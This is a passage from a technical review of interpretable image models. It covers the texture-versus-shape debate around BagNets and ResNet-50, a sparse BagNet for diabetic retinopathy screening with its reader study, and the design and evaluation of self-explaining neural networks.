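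The result shows that the networks rely on similar regions, but they may combine them differently. One network could add up the evidence from a dog's eyes and nose while another uses their arrangement, and masking the face would make both perform worse. The deeper networks stayed more confident than VGG-16 after masking, which Brendel and Bethge take as a sign that the deeper networks use relationships over larger distances. They conclude that VGG-16 is the closest of the four to a bag-of-features model.

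### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, reached a related conclusion from a different experiment. Their support is only partly independent, since Brendel and Bethge were two of the paper's senior authors. The team used style transfer, which redraws one image with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories.

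Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's and 17.2% of VGG-16's. AlexNet, the oldest network in the comparison, was the least biased toward texture, with 42.9% matching the shape.

This preference depends heavily on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images reached 79.0% top-5 accuracy on them, and its share of shape answers rose to 81%. BagNet-33 reached only 48.9% after the same training, and BagNet-9 10.0%. ResNet-50 can evidently learn to use information that spans more than a small patch, but training on ordinary ImageNet photographs does little to encourage this.

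Less drastic changes to training can also make networks rely more on shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers from 19.5% to 62.2% with colour distortion, blur, noise, larger crops and longer training. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. They attributed part of the texture bias to the standard use of random crops in training, which can be as small as 8% of an image and often cut off the outline of an object.

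A preference for texture is not quite the same as a reliance on local features. Geirhos and colleagues count any region with uniform statistics as texture, including a picture filled with bottles. A network that labels such a picture "bottle" may be responding to the small shapes of the individual bottles. BagNets also respond to small shapes, such as beaks and typewriter keys.

### Removing one kind of feature at a time

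Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the finding. They argue that images with conflicting shape and texture show which cue a network favours, but the important question is which cue it needs to recognise an ordinary photograph. The images also put the false texture on both the background and the object, so texture takes up more of the picture.

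They instead suppressed one kind of feature and measured how much accuracy remained. They took 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and altered them in four ways. Cutting an image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its global shape. Using a 6 × 6 grid disrupts local shape as well. A bilateral filter reduces texture by smoothing fine detail while preserving strong edges, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people classified the same images after seeing each for a fifth of a second.

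The table shows each model's accuracy as a share of its accuracy on the original images. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network, and the CLIP model is a vision transformer.

| Suppressed feature | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, newer recipe | ConvNeXtV2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.9% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% | 64.7% | 75.8% |
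| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 96.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the 6 × 6 shuffle reduced accuracy more than smoothing did for 88% of them. Networks for medical images, however, depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

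The experiment can separate local shape from texture only if each alteration removes one and spares the other. Burgert and colleagues checked this by measuring edges and fine detail in the altered images. The 6 × 6 shuffle left the texture measures unchanged and reduced the shape measures to 18% of their original value. The filter kept 80% of shape but also 52% of texture. The shuffle therefore removed much more of its target than the filter did, and this alone could explain some of the larger drop in accuracy under the shuffle.

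Shuffling also creates artificial edges, or seams, where the pieces meet. When Burgert and colleagues drew only the seams of an 8 × 8 shuffle onto intact images, the accuracy of the basic ResNet-50 fell to 54.0%. The full shuffle reduced it to 6.9%, so the seams account for a good part, but not all, of the loss of accuracy.

These results are less of a problem for Brendel and Bethge than the paper's title suggests. Each piece of a 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, barely larger than a BagNet-33 patch. Only about 2% of the possible 33 × 33 patches fit inside a piece without crossing a seam, so the shuffle would destroy most of a BagNet's evidence too. The pieces of a 3 × 3 grid are about 75 pixels wide, and the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when they were shuffled. A network that adds up local features could produce both results. They don't prove that ResNet-50 works this way,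 because people perceive whole shapes and coped even better with the 3 × 3 shuffle.

#### The dispute since 2025

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for the unequal strength of the alterations. They described each image by a fixed set of handcrafted features and computed a ratio $J$, which is how far apart the categories lie divided by how spread out the images are within each category. The damage that an alteration does is then

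$$1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

When Jiang and colleagues compared similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested, including ResNet-50, lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting shapes, which again suggests reliance on texture. But they also changed the alterations, using a Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter and smoothly warping the image instead of shuffling its pieces. Burgert and colleagues found that Gaussian blur preserved less shape than the bilateral filter, so the reversal may come from the new alterations as much as from matching the levels of damage.

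Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagree about which texture they see in an image whose shape and texture conflict. Kim and colleagues made cleaner images that present either a shape or a texture. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on these images and 0.77 on those by Geirhos and colleagues, where 0.5 means no preference. This is weak evidence that ResNet-50 is neutral in general, because Kim and colleagues chose ten classes with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, and a different choice could shift the balance.

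So whether ResNet-50 prefers texture to shape depends on how researchers define and remove each. There is much stronger evidence that it relies heavily on local features, whether of texture or of shape.

### Why newer networks differ from BagNets

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested directly whether networks use the arrangement of parts. They generated 72 pairs of animal pictures, with both pictures in a pair made of the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network scores on a pair only if it recognises both animals, which would happen by chance in about 1% of pairs.

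| Network | Pairs with both animals correct |
|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 2.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 1.4% |
| BagNet-33 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on class labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 77.8% |

ResNet-50 is closer to the BagNets than to the best models. The two highest-scoring networks in the table are vision transformers trained without ImageNet class labels: DINOv2 learned from images alone, and SigLIP from images with captions. SigLIP has about the same ImageNet accuracy as the ViT-B/16 trained on class labels (75.0% and 76.4%), so how much a network uses the arrangement cannot be judged from its ImageNet accuracy. The pictures are artificial paintings, and their unfamiliar style may cause some of the BagNets' errors. It is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points.

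Doshi and colleagues also restricted the attention layers of DINOv2. The score collapsed when each patch in the middle layers could attend only to its close neighbours, but hardly changed when it could attend only to more distant patches. A BagNet cannot combine information over such distances.

BagNets are therefore a good approximation of VGG-16 and a rough one of a ResNet-50 with basic training. They are a poor model of today's strongest vision networks, and their heatmaps should not be used to explain what those networks did. Brendel and Bethge also suggest a use that does not depend on this similarity, which is to train BagNets with several patch sizes on a dataset. This gives a lower bound on the accuracy that small patches alone can achieve, which shows whether a high score on that dataset requires understanding how parts fit together.

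## A sparse BagNet for diabetic retinopathy screening

In some medical images, small patches contain most of what a diagnosis needs. Retinal photographs used to screen for diabetic retinopathy are one example. In this disease, diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina. Graders look for lesions such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in vessel walls), haemorrhages and exudates (deposits from leaking vessels). They grade each image 0 (no disease), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) or 4 (proliferative, when new vessels grow).

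Early lesions are small and scattered, and a few are enough for a diagnosis wherever they lie. A BagNet adds up evidence from patches and ignores their arrangement, so it loses little diagnostic information here. A patch of 33 × 33 pixels covers only 0.4% of a 512 × 512 image but can contain a whole microaneurysm. A network that marks suspicious spots could be especially useful for mild disease, which usually causes no symptoms and is hard even for experienced ophthalmologists to detect.

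### A penalty on evidence

Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, found that an ordinary BagNet produced cluttered evidence maps for retinal images. Many patches of healthy tissue counted for or against disease, so a clinician could not easily see what had decided the prediction. They added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{CE}(y, p) + \lambda \sum_{i,j,c} \left|A_c^{ij}\right|$$

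The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is small when the network gives the correct class $y$ a high probability. $A_c^{ij}$ is the score for class $c$ of the patch at row $i$ and column $j$ of the map, and these scores still average to the logit. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the disease scores in one map add up to +500 over some patches and −400 over others, while a second map has only positive scores, which add up to 100. Both maps give the same logit, but the penalty is 900λ for the first and 100λ for the second, so training favours maps in which evidence does not cancel out. The penalty alone does not favour a few large scores over many small ones, since it is the same for ten scores of 10 as for a hundred scores of 1. The evidence probably concentrates on lesions because of the data. Healthy-looking tissue appears in both healthy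 and diseased eyes, so giving it nonzero scores improves the predictions too little to offset the added penalty.

Because the penalty acts during training, the network learns to base its decision on fewer patches. Hiding the weak cells of a finished map would change only how the map looks. Djoumessi and colleagues chose the largest penalty weight λ that did not reduce performance on validation images too much.

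They tested the maps on 15 images in which an ophthalmologist had marked the lesions. Of the patches with positive disease scores, 21.9% contained a marked lesion without the penalty and 79.1% with it. The ophthalmologist then re-examined the remaining patches and judged that almost all probably contained lesions she had missed, although seeing them singled out may have influenced her.

The penalty reduced accuracy slightly. In detecting moderate or worse disease, ResNet-50 was correct on 94.2% of images, the ordinary BagNet on 93.6% and the sparse BagNet on 92.8%. Their AUCs were 0.960, 0.957 and 0.937. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The penalty lowered AUC more than the restriction to small patches did.

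### Accuracy in the 2025 study

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried the harder task of separating healthy eyes from those with any retinopathy, including mild cases. They used photographs from a Californian screening programme, released for a Kaggle competition. An automatic quality filter reduced 88,702 images to 45,923, so the results apply to fairly clear photographs. They used about 75% of these images for training, 10% for validation and 15% for testing, and kept all images of each person in the same group.

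They trained a ResNet-50 with the same data and procedure. The two networks scored as follows on the 6,956 test images, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images a network flags, and specificity is the share of healthy images it does not flag.

| | Sparse BagNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.6% (90.0–91.3) | 91.4% (90.7–92.1) |
| AUC | 0.904 (0.894–0.913) | 0.935 (0.927–0.943) |
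| Sensitivity | 70.9% (68.8–72.9) | 76.5% (74.5–78.4) |
| Specificity | 97.7% (97.3–98.1) | 96.7% (96.2–97.2) |

Djoumessi and colleagues call the two networks comparable, and their accuracies are similar. But accuracy is a poor measure of missed disease here because 74% of the test images are healthy. The sparse BagNet missed about 535 of the 1,838 diseased images, while ResNet-50 missed about 432, though the sparse BagNet raised about 50 fewer false alarms. Lowering its threshold for flagging disease would catch more cases, but its lower AUC means that it separates diseased from healthy images less well overall than ResNet-50 does.

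They also tested both networks on ten other datasets without retraining. For six of the eleven datasets, they could check whether the highlighted regions contained lesions, because clinicians had marked the lesions.

| Dataset | Accuracy, sparse BagNet | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Regions with lesions, sparse BagNet | Regions with lesions, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (USA) | 90.6% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 65.6% |
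| IDRiD (India) | 89.1% | 88.2% | 80.4% | 14.0% |
| E-Ophtha (France) | 90.3% | 93.3% | 65.6% | 3.0% |
| FGA-DR (UAE) | 79.9% | 76.3% | 87.2% | 33.6% |
| DIARETDB1 (Finland) | 83.1% | 74.2% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| DDR (China) | 82.5% | 88.7% | 96.5% | 24.9% |
| DR2 (Brazil) | 87.9% | 87.6% | – | – |
| APTOS (India) | 97.3% | 94.9% | – | – |
| FCM-UNA (Paraguay) | 77.3% | 87.7% | – | – |
| Messidor-1 (France) | 88.9% | 89.3% | – | – |
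| Messidor-2 (France) | 82.9% | 85.1% | – | – |

The sparse BagNet and ResNet-50 were each more accurate on five of the ten external datasets. On DDR, by far the largest with 12,513 images, the sparse BagNet detected 66.9% of diseased eyes and ResNet-50 detected 80.0%. None of the datasets came from Africa.

### How often the maps point to lesions

Three ophthalmologists marked lesions in 65 Kaggle test photographs, 20 with mild and 45 with moderate disease. The researchers drew patch-sized boxes around the regions with the most evidence, up to 12 per image, and measured the share of boxes that contained a marked lesion. The paper reports this share as 94.1% in the comparison with ResNet-50 and 96.0% elsewhere. It was 97.0% for moderate disease but 78.3% for mild disease, where there are fewer lesions.

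Guided backpropagation, the post-hoc method in the table, passes the class score backwards through ResNet-50 to the pixels and keeps only positive signals. Its boxes were much less likely to contain lesions, especially on the external datasets. ResNet-50 may still have used the lesions, because the map may have misrepresented what the network used. With the sparse BagNet, the patch scores are the terms of the logit, so a high share of boxes with lesions shows that the strongest evidence came from patches with lesions. The measure does not count lesions that the boxes missed.

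The boxes also helped explain false alarms. Two clinicians examined 30 images that the sparse BagNet had confidently but wrongly classified as diseased. The boxes usually contained real abnormalities, such as microaneurysms, but these were too few or too mild for a diagnosis. In some cases, a single microaneurysm was enough for one clinician to diagnose retinopathy but not for the other.

### The study with ophthalmologists

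Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, judged whether images showed retinopathy. They worked first without AI, then with the network's predicted class and confidence, and finally with up to 12 boxes around suspicious regions as well. Each of these three conditions had 60 images, with 20 healthy, 20 mild and 20 moderate cases. The researchers chose the images so that the network was right on 15 of every 20 (75%).

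| | Without AI | With prediction | With prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy, moderate | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| Mean time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

(The accuracies for moderate disease follow from the other rows.)

The prediction alone raised the ophthalmologists' accuracy by 14.7 percentage points. Adding the boxes raised it by only 2.8 more, and the confidence intervals without and with boxes overlapped widely (71.1–80.0% and 74.1–82.5%). The prediction alone did not significantly change how long the ophthalmologists took, but adding the boxes cut the time by about a quarter.

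The boxes may have helped more with mild disease, where accuracy rose by 13.4 points with the prediction and by another 11.6 with the boxes. However, the difference between the two AI conditions, which is the comparison that tests the boxes themselves, was not significant (*p* = 0.13). Djoumessi and colleagues stress that only the condition with boxes differed significantly from working without AI, but this does not show that the boxes helped. The total gain for mild disease was 25 points, not the 17.5% given in the paper's introduction, which is the gain over all images.

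The network alone scored 75%, and the ophthalmologists with AI did little better. For mild cases, the boxes brought them close to the network's 75%, perhaps because they checked the evidence and agreed, or because the boxes made them more willing to defer. If they had only deferred more, their accuracy should have fallen on images that the network got wrong. Djoumessi and colleagues found no significant fall, but with only 15 such images and six readers per condition, they could have missed a moderate one.

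For images the network got right, they report that boxes improved readers' accuracy over the prediction alone, with *p* < 0.0001. This is hard to reconcile with the totals, which differ by only 10 answers out of 360, and with the lack of a detectable change on the other images. Their statistical model also treats the answers as independent, although each reader gave 60 answers per condition and several readers judged each image. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

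The researchers do not report randomising the order of the conditions. If the readers completed them in the order the paper numbers them, practice may explain some of the extra speed. The study also had no condition with boxes from guided backpropagation or in random places, so it cannot show whether the benefit depends on boxes that reflect the network's actual evidence or whether any plausible boxes would help as much.

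### Diseases with larger signs

A BagNet cannot relate distant patches, so it can estimate the size of a lesion larger than a patch only from the number of patches that respond.

The 2023 experiments showed a related failure. When Djoumessi and colleagues trained the networks to predict all five grades, the sparse BagNet recognised no severe cases and labelled about 95% of them moderate. It recognised 22% of proliferative cases. Its overall accuracy was still 85.0%, against 86.2% for ResNet-50, because these two grades make up only 4% of the images. A patient graded moderate would still be sent to a specialist, but the grade would understate the urgency.

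The penalty probably caused much of the failure, since an ordinary BagNet with the same patch size recognised 52% of severe and 43% of proliferative cases. Djoumessi and colleagues instead blamed the larger lesions in these grades. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens, 2025) also points to the small number of late-stage images in the training data.

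The same 2025 paper compared networks on age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina with larger lesions. An ordinary BagNet chose the correct severity level out of six for 74.5% of images, compared with 78.2% for ResNet-50. On the five grades of diabetic retinopathy, their accuracy was nearly equal, at 85.9% and 85.7%. Adding attention layers after the BagNet raised its accuracy on macular degeneration to 76.8%, or 77.3% with the sparsity penalty. The prediction is still an exact sum over a map, but attention lets each cell use information from other patches, so a cell no longer depends only on its own patch as it does in an ordinary BagNet.

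The group has also adapted the sparse BagNet to predict how macular degeneration progresses over time (Gervelmeyer, Mueller and colleagues, *Interpretable-by-design Deep Survival Analysis*, 2024). It has also combined BagNets with learned prototypes to detect deposits under the retina (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, *This actually looks like that*, 2024).

### Keeping a standard backbone

In *Soft-CAM*, Djoumessi and Berens (2025) changed only the end of a standard ResNet-50. The modified network scores each cell of its final feature map and averages the scores, which can be penalised during training. In detecting any retinopathy, the version with a sparsity penalty was 89.5% accurate, compared with 89.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On chest X-rays, the figures were 94.1% and 95.3%.

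Pneumonia can cover a large part of a lung, and the sparsity penalty left out relevant areas when it did. A ridge penalty, which shrinks large scores most but rarely makes any score exactly zero, produced maps that covered more of the region radiologists had marked. A different penalty can therefore suit more extensive disease, provided the network also processes regions larger than small patches.

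The wider view makes the evidence harder to locate. For images of 512 × 512 pixels, the map has only 16 × 16 cells, and each cell can depend on a region 427 pixels across, which is most of the image. On the 65 annotated retinal photographs, 52% of the 15 highest-ranked patches contained a lesion, compared with 38% for guided backpropagation. The sparse BagNet reached 94.1%, although the two studies selected patches differently. In a deletion test on the retinal images, removing the top-ranked patches reduced the network's confidence more with guided backpropagation. Each method explained a different network, so this result may partly reflect differences between the networks.

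Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *TTE-CAM*, went further and converted a trained ResNet-50 without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 89.9%, and the maps were identical to ordinary class activation maps, because averaging and classifying in either order gives the same logits. The conversion makes the map an explicit step in the prediction but adds no new information to it. The sparse BagNet's evidence is more precise because of its small patches and the penalty during training.

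## Self-explaining neural networks: a weighted sum of concepts whose weights depend on the input

A BagNet performs poorly when the evidence is larger than a patch. A self-explaining neural network (SENN) can use the whole input, because only its last step is restricted, which must be a weighted sum of concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola derived this design by relaxing linear regression one part at a time.

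### From linear regression to a SENN

Linear regression multiplies each input $x_i$ by a fixed weight $\theta_i$ and adds up the products. The first change is to let a neural network choose the weights for each input. Leaving out the constant, the model becomes

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, x_i$$

In the flat-price example, the weight on distance from the centre could now be −10 for a large flat and −4 for a studio. A feature's weight for a particular input is its relevance score.

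The second change replaces the raw inputs with concepts. A single pixel means nothing to a person, so a function $h$ first turns the image into $k$ numbers, each of which indicates how strongly one concept is present:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

The concepts can be sums over groups of inputs, filters designed by experts, or distances to example images. A second neural network can also learn them, as in the image experiments.

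A classifier needs a separate relevance score for every pair of concept and class. Suppose a SENN for handwritten digits uses three concepts to distinguish a 7 from a 2.

| Concept | Value | Score for 7 | Contribution to 7 | Score for 2 | Contribution to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Loop | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Horizontal bar | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
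| Logit | | | 5.7 | | 2.8 |

The network answers 7. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's explanations show only the scores for the predicted class, which would make the horizontal bar look important. But the bar supports 2 almost as strongly, and most of the difference between the two logits comes from the diagonal stroke. A SENN's explanation therefore omits the evidence for other classes, as does a BagNet heatmap for a single class.

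The last change replaces the plain sum with a more general function $g$, the aggregator:

$$f(x) = g\big(\theta_1(x)h_1(x), \dots, \theta_k(x)h_k(x)\big)$$

The aggregator could, for example, multiply each term by a fixed positive number before adding. The experiments all used a plain sum.

### Five conditions and a loss

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call a model of this form self-explaining if it meets five conditions:

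1. The aggregator handles each term separately, so the effect of one term does not depend on the others.
2. Raising a term never lowers the output.
3. Relevance scores change slowly. Near any input, the change in the scores is at most some constant times the change in the concepts. The constant may differ from one region of the input space to another.
4. People can understand each concept.
5. There are few concepts.

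A plain sum meets the first two conditions automatically. The fourth and fifth depend on the task and the reader, and no formula can check them. Training has to encourage the third.

If the relevance scores were fixed numbers, each would be the slope of the output with respect to its concept, meaning how fast the output rises as the concept's value rises. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want the scores to behave like slopes near each input. They cannot easily measure slopes with respect to learned concepts, so they use the chain rule to restate the requirement in terms of the raw input. Let $J_h(x)$ be the table of slopes of every concept with respect to every raw input. If the scores act as slopes, the gradient of the output, $\nabla_x f(x)$, should equal $\theta(x)^{\top} J_h(x)$. Training penalises the difference:

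$$\text{loss} = \mathcal{L}_y\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_h(x) \right\| + \xi\, \mathcal{L}_h(x, \hat{x})$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is the stability penalty, weighted by λ. The third, weighted by ξ, trains the concepts. A decoder reconstructs the input from the concept values alone, and $\mathcal{L}_h$ grows with the difference between the input $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. This stops the concepts from discarding too much information. A sparsity penalty also pushes concept values towards zero, so that a few concepts describe each input with little overlap.

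The loss does not refer to human concepts such as strokes or loops. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) identifies this as the main difference between self-explaining networks and concept bottleneck models, which learn concepts that people have labelled. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show what a concept means by displaying a few training images that give it the highest values.

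### Why the form alone guarantees nothing

If a SENN has one input, which also serves as its only concept, then $h(x) = x$. If its relevance score is $\theta(x) = x$, its output is $f(x) = x^2$. At $x = 3$, the model multiplies a concept value of 3 by a score of 3 and gets 9. The slope there is 6, so increasing the input by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.6, to 9.61. A reader who treats the score as a regression weight would expect a rise of only about 0.3. The stability penalty is the difference between the slope and the score, here 6 − 3 = 3.

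The product 3 × 3 is still an exact account of how the model computed 9. But any function can be written as such a sum. Given a function $f$ of several inputs, we can set each relevance score to $f(x)\,x_i / \lVert x \rVert^2$, where $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared inputs. Multiplying each score by its input $x_i$ and adding the results gives $f(x)$ wherever the inputs are not all zero. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) therefore describes the model, without further restrictions, as no more interpretable than a simple multilayer network.

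With one input, completely removing the mismatch between the weight and the slope also removes the model's flexibility. The slope of $\theta(x)x$ is $\theta(x) + x\theta'(x)$, which differs from the weight by $x\theta'(x)$, and the penalty is the size of this difference. On an interval that does not contain zero, the penalty is zero everywhere only if $\theta'(x) = 0$ everywhere. The weight is then constant and the model is ordinary linear regression.

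With several inputs, the penalty can be zero while the weights still vary. Take a standard network that uses only weighted sums and the rule that sets negative numbers to zero (ReLU), with no added constants (biases). Doubling all its inputs doubles its output. For such a network,

$$f(x) = \nabla f(x)^{\top} x$$

wherever the gradient exists, which is almost everywhere. If we define the relevance scores as the gradient, the network has the form of a SENN and its stability penalty is exactly zero, although nobody has changed anything about how it works.

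The function max(*a*, *b*), which a small network of this kind can compute, shows the problem. Its weights are 1 and 0 at *a* = 5.0 and *b* = 4.9, but 0 and 1 at *a* = 4.9 and *b* = 5.0. This tiny change in the input reverses the explanation, which violates the third condition at the boundary where *a* equals *b*. The penalty is zero on both sides of the boundary, so training on examples from either side would not reveal the jump. A deep ReLU network can have very many such boundaries. A low penalty therefore shows that the scores match the local slopes, but not that they stay similar between nearby inputs. B-cos networks later made exact input-dependent linear maps work on ImageNet.

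### Accuracy

On MNIST, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reached 99.11% accuracy without the stability penalty and 98.7% at its strongest setting (λ = 1). The model whose explanations they illustrate reached 99.03%. They describe 99.11% as slightly above typical results for LeNet, the small convolutional network that their design modifies. The drop from 99.11% to 98.7% raises the number of errors on the 10,000 test images from 89 to about 130.

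The second task used data on COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The model predicted COMPAS's risk scores from data about each person, using the raw features as concepts. It was 82.02% accurate, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, so letting the weights vary evidently helped. The paper gives no accuracy for a standard neural network on this task, so we don't know how much accuracy, if any, the SENN structure loses. On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, a moderate stability penalty often improved accuracy, probably because it reduced overfitting.

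On CIFAR-10, SENN reached 78.56% accuracy, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call "on par for models of that size". Standard networks had already done much better. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues reported 91.25% for a 20-layer ResNet and 93.57% for one with 110 layers. These results are not directly comparable with SENN's, because He and colleagues also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the images, which raises accuracy.

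*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) provides a closer comparison, testing SENN and a network trained only for accuracy in the same set of experiments. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and QuickDraw contains sketches.

| Dataset | Standard network | SENN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 90.4% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 77.8% |
| QuickDraw | 85.3% | 85.5% |

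The paper proposes a competing method, so its researchers had less reason to tune SENN carefully. But their CIFAR-10 result for SENN is close to the original one, and the standard network scores about seven points higher. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola presented their results as progress towards showing that the conflict between interpretability and performance is a "false dichotomy". The evidence supports their claim for digits and sketches, but not for photographs, even small ones.

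### Tests of faithfulness and stability

To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed features one at a time, measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell, and correlated these drops with the relevance scores. They compared SENN with LIME and with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the features according to their average effect in different combinations. They used several small public datasets and report an advantage for SENN.

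The test suits SENN unusually well because they remove a feature by setting its relevance score to zero, which lowers the logit by exactly that feature's term in the sum. The drop therefore follows almost directly from the score being tested. The test also misses part of a feature's influence, because the feature still enters the network that computes the other scores. Suppose a SENN computes $3x_1(1 + x_2)$ by giving $x_1$ a score of $3(1 + x_2)$ and $x_2$ a score of zero. Setting the score of $x_2$ to zero changes nothing, so $x_2$ appears irrelevant in the test, even though raising it from 0 to 1 doubles the output. The stability penalty would detect this mismatch.

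For stability, they searched the neighbourhood of each input for the change that altered the explanation most, relative to the size of the change:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert \theta(x) - \theta(x') \rVert}{\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert}$$

A lower value means a more stable explanation. For the post-hoc methods, the method's output replaced $\theta$ and the raw input replaced $h$. SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than all the other methods, including LIME, SHAP and several kinds of saliency map. In one example, faint noise on an image of a digit changed a standard network's predicted probability by no more than 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations changed visibly.

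The search was more thorough for SENN, because it could follow the gradients of SENN's explanations towards the worst case. It could try only 40 inputs for LIME, which is slow to compute, and 200 for the other methods. A weaker search finds less instability, so this difference favoured the post-hoc methods. The denominator of $\hat{L}$, however, favours SENN when the concepts are learned. If a small change to the image changes the concept values greatly, the denominator is large and $\hat{L}$ stays low, even though a reader would see a very different explanation. On COMPAS, the concepts are the raw features, so the denominators are the same. Two people in that dataset who differed only in whether they were recorded as African American got more consistent explanations from a SENN trained with the penalty than from one trained without it.

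### Whether the learned concepts mean anything

A reader can interpret a term of the sum only if its concept has a recognisable meaning. On MNIST, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe one learned concept as diagonal strokes, mostly from sevens, and another as stylised twos. On CIFAR-10, the concepts mainly captured dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. These sometimes helped to explain errors. When the network misclassified a deer as a ship, the explanation suggested that the blue background had caused the error.

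*Concept Activation Regions* (2022) compares SENN's concepts with human ones more systematically. The study trained a SENN with five concepts on MNIST and measured the correlation between each concept's relevance and four features of handwriting, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| SENN concept | Loop | Vertical line | Horizontal line | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.28 | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
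| 2 | −0.50 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| 3 | −0.47 | 0.10 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.00 | −0.63 | 0.07 |

The study matches concept 2 with vertical lines, concept 3 with horizontal lines and concept 5 with loops. These matches are loose. Concept 2 is tied almost as closely to the absence of curves as to vertical lines, and concept 5 is tied more closely to the absence of horizontal lines than to loops. Concepts 1 and 4 match none of the four features tested well. They might correspond to something the study did not test, but a user would have to work out what.

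Sawada and Nakamura report in *C-SENN* (2022) that SENN's concepts become less interpretable in complex images of driving scenes. They added contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell similar pairs of examples from dissimilar ones, and found that the concepts became easier to understand. *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (2024) describes how, when concept-based models are trained on several kinds of image, such as photographs and drawings, images of the same class can activate different concepts depending on their kind. The explanation "this concept was present" then has no stable meaning across the data.

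#### Explanations that change when the prediction does not

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, found that small changes to an image could greatly alter SENN's explanation without changing the predicted label. In one case, the network still classified a slightly altered 9 as a 9, but the image's concept values had become close to those of a 2. Across the MNIST test set, an altered image's concept values were often closer to those of a different digit than an unaltered image's values are to those of the most similar image of the same digit.

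The relevance scores barely changed, so the stability penalty had worked as intended. But the penalty applies to $\theta$, and nothing in the loss requires $h$ to be stable. Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in PrototypeDL, an earlier network that compares an image with learned prototypes. Its weights are constant, so it meets SENN's third condition perfectly. Yet a slightly altered image of a 2 was closest to a prototype of a 0, even though the network still classified it as a 2.

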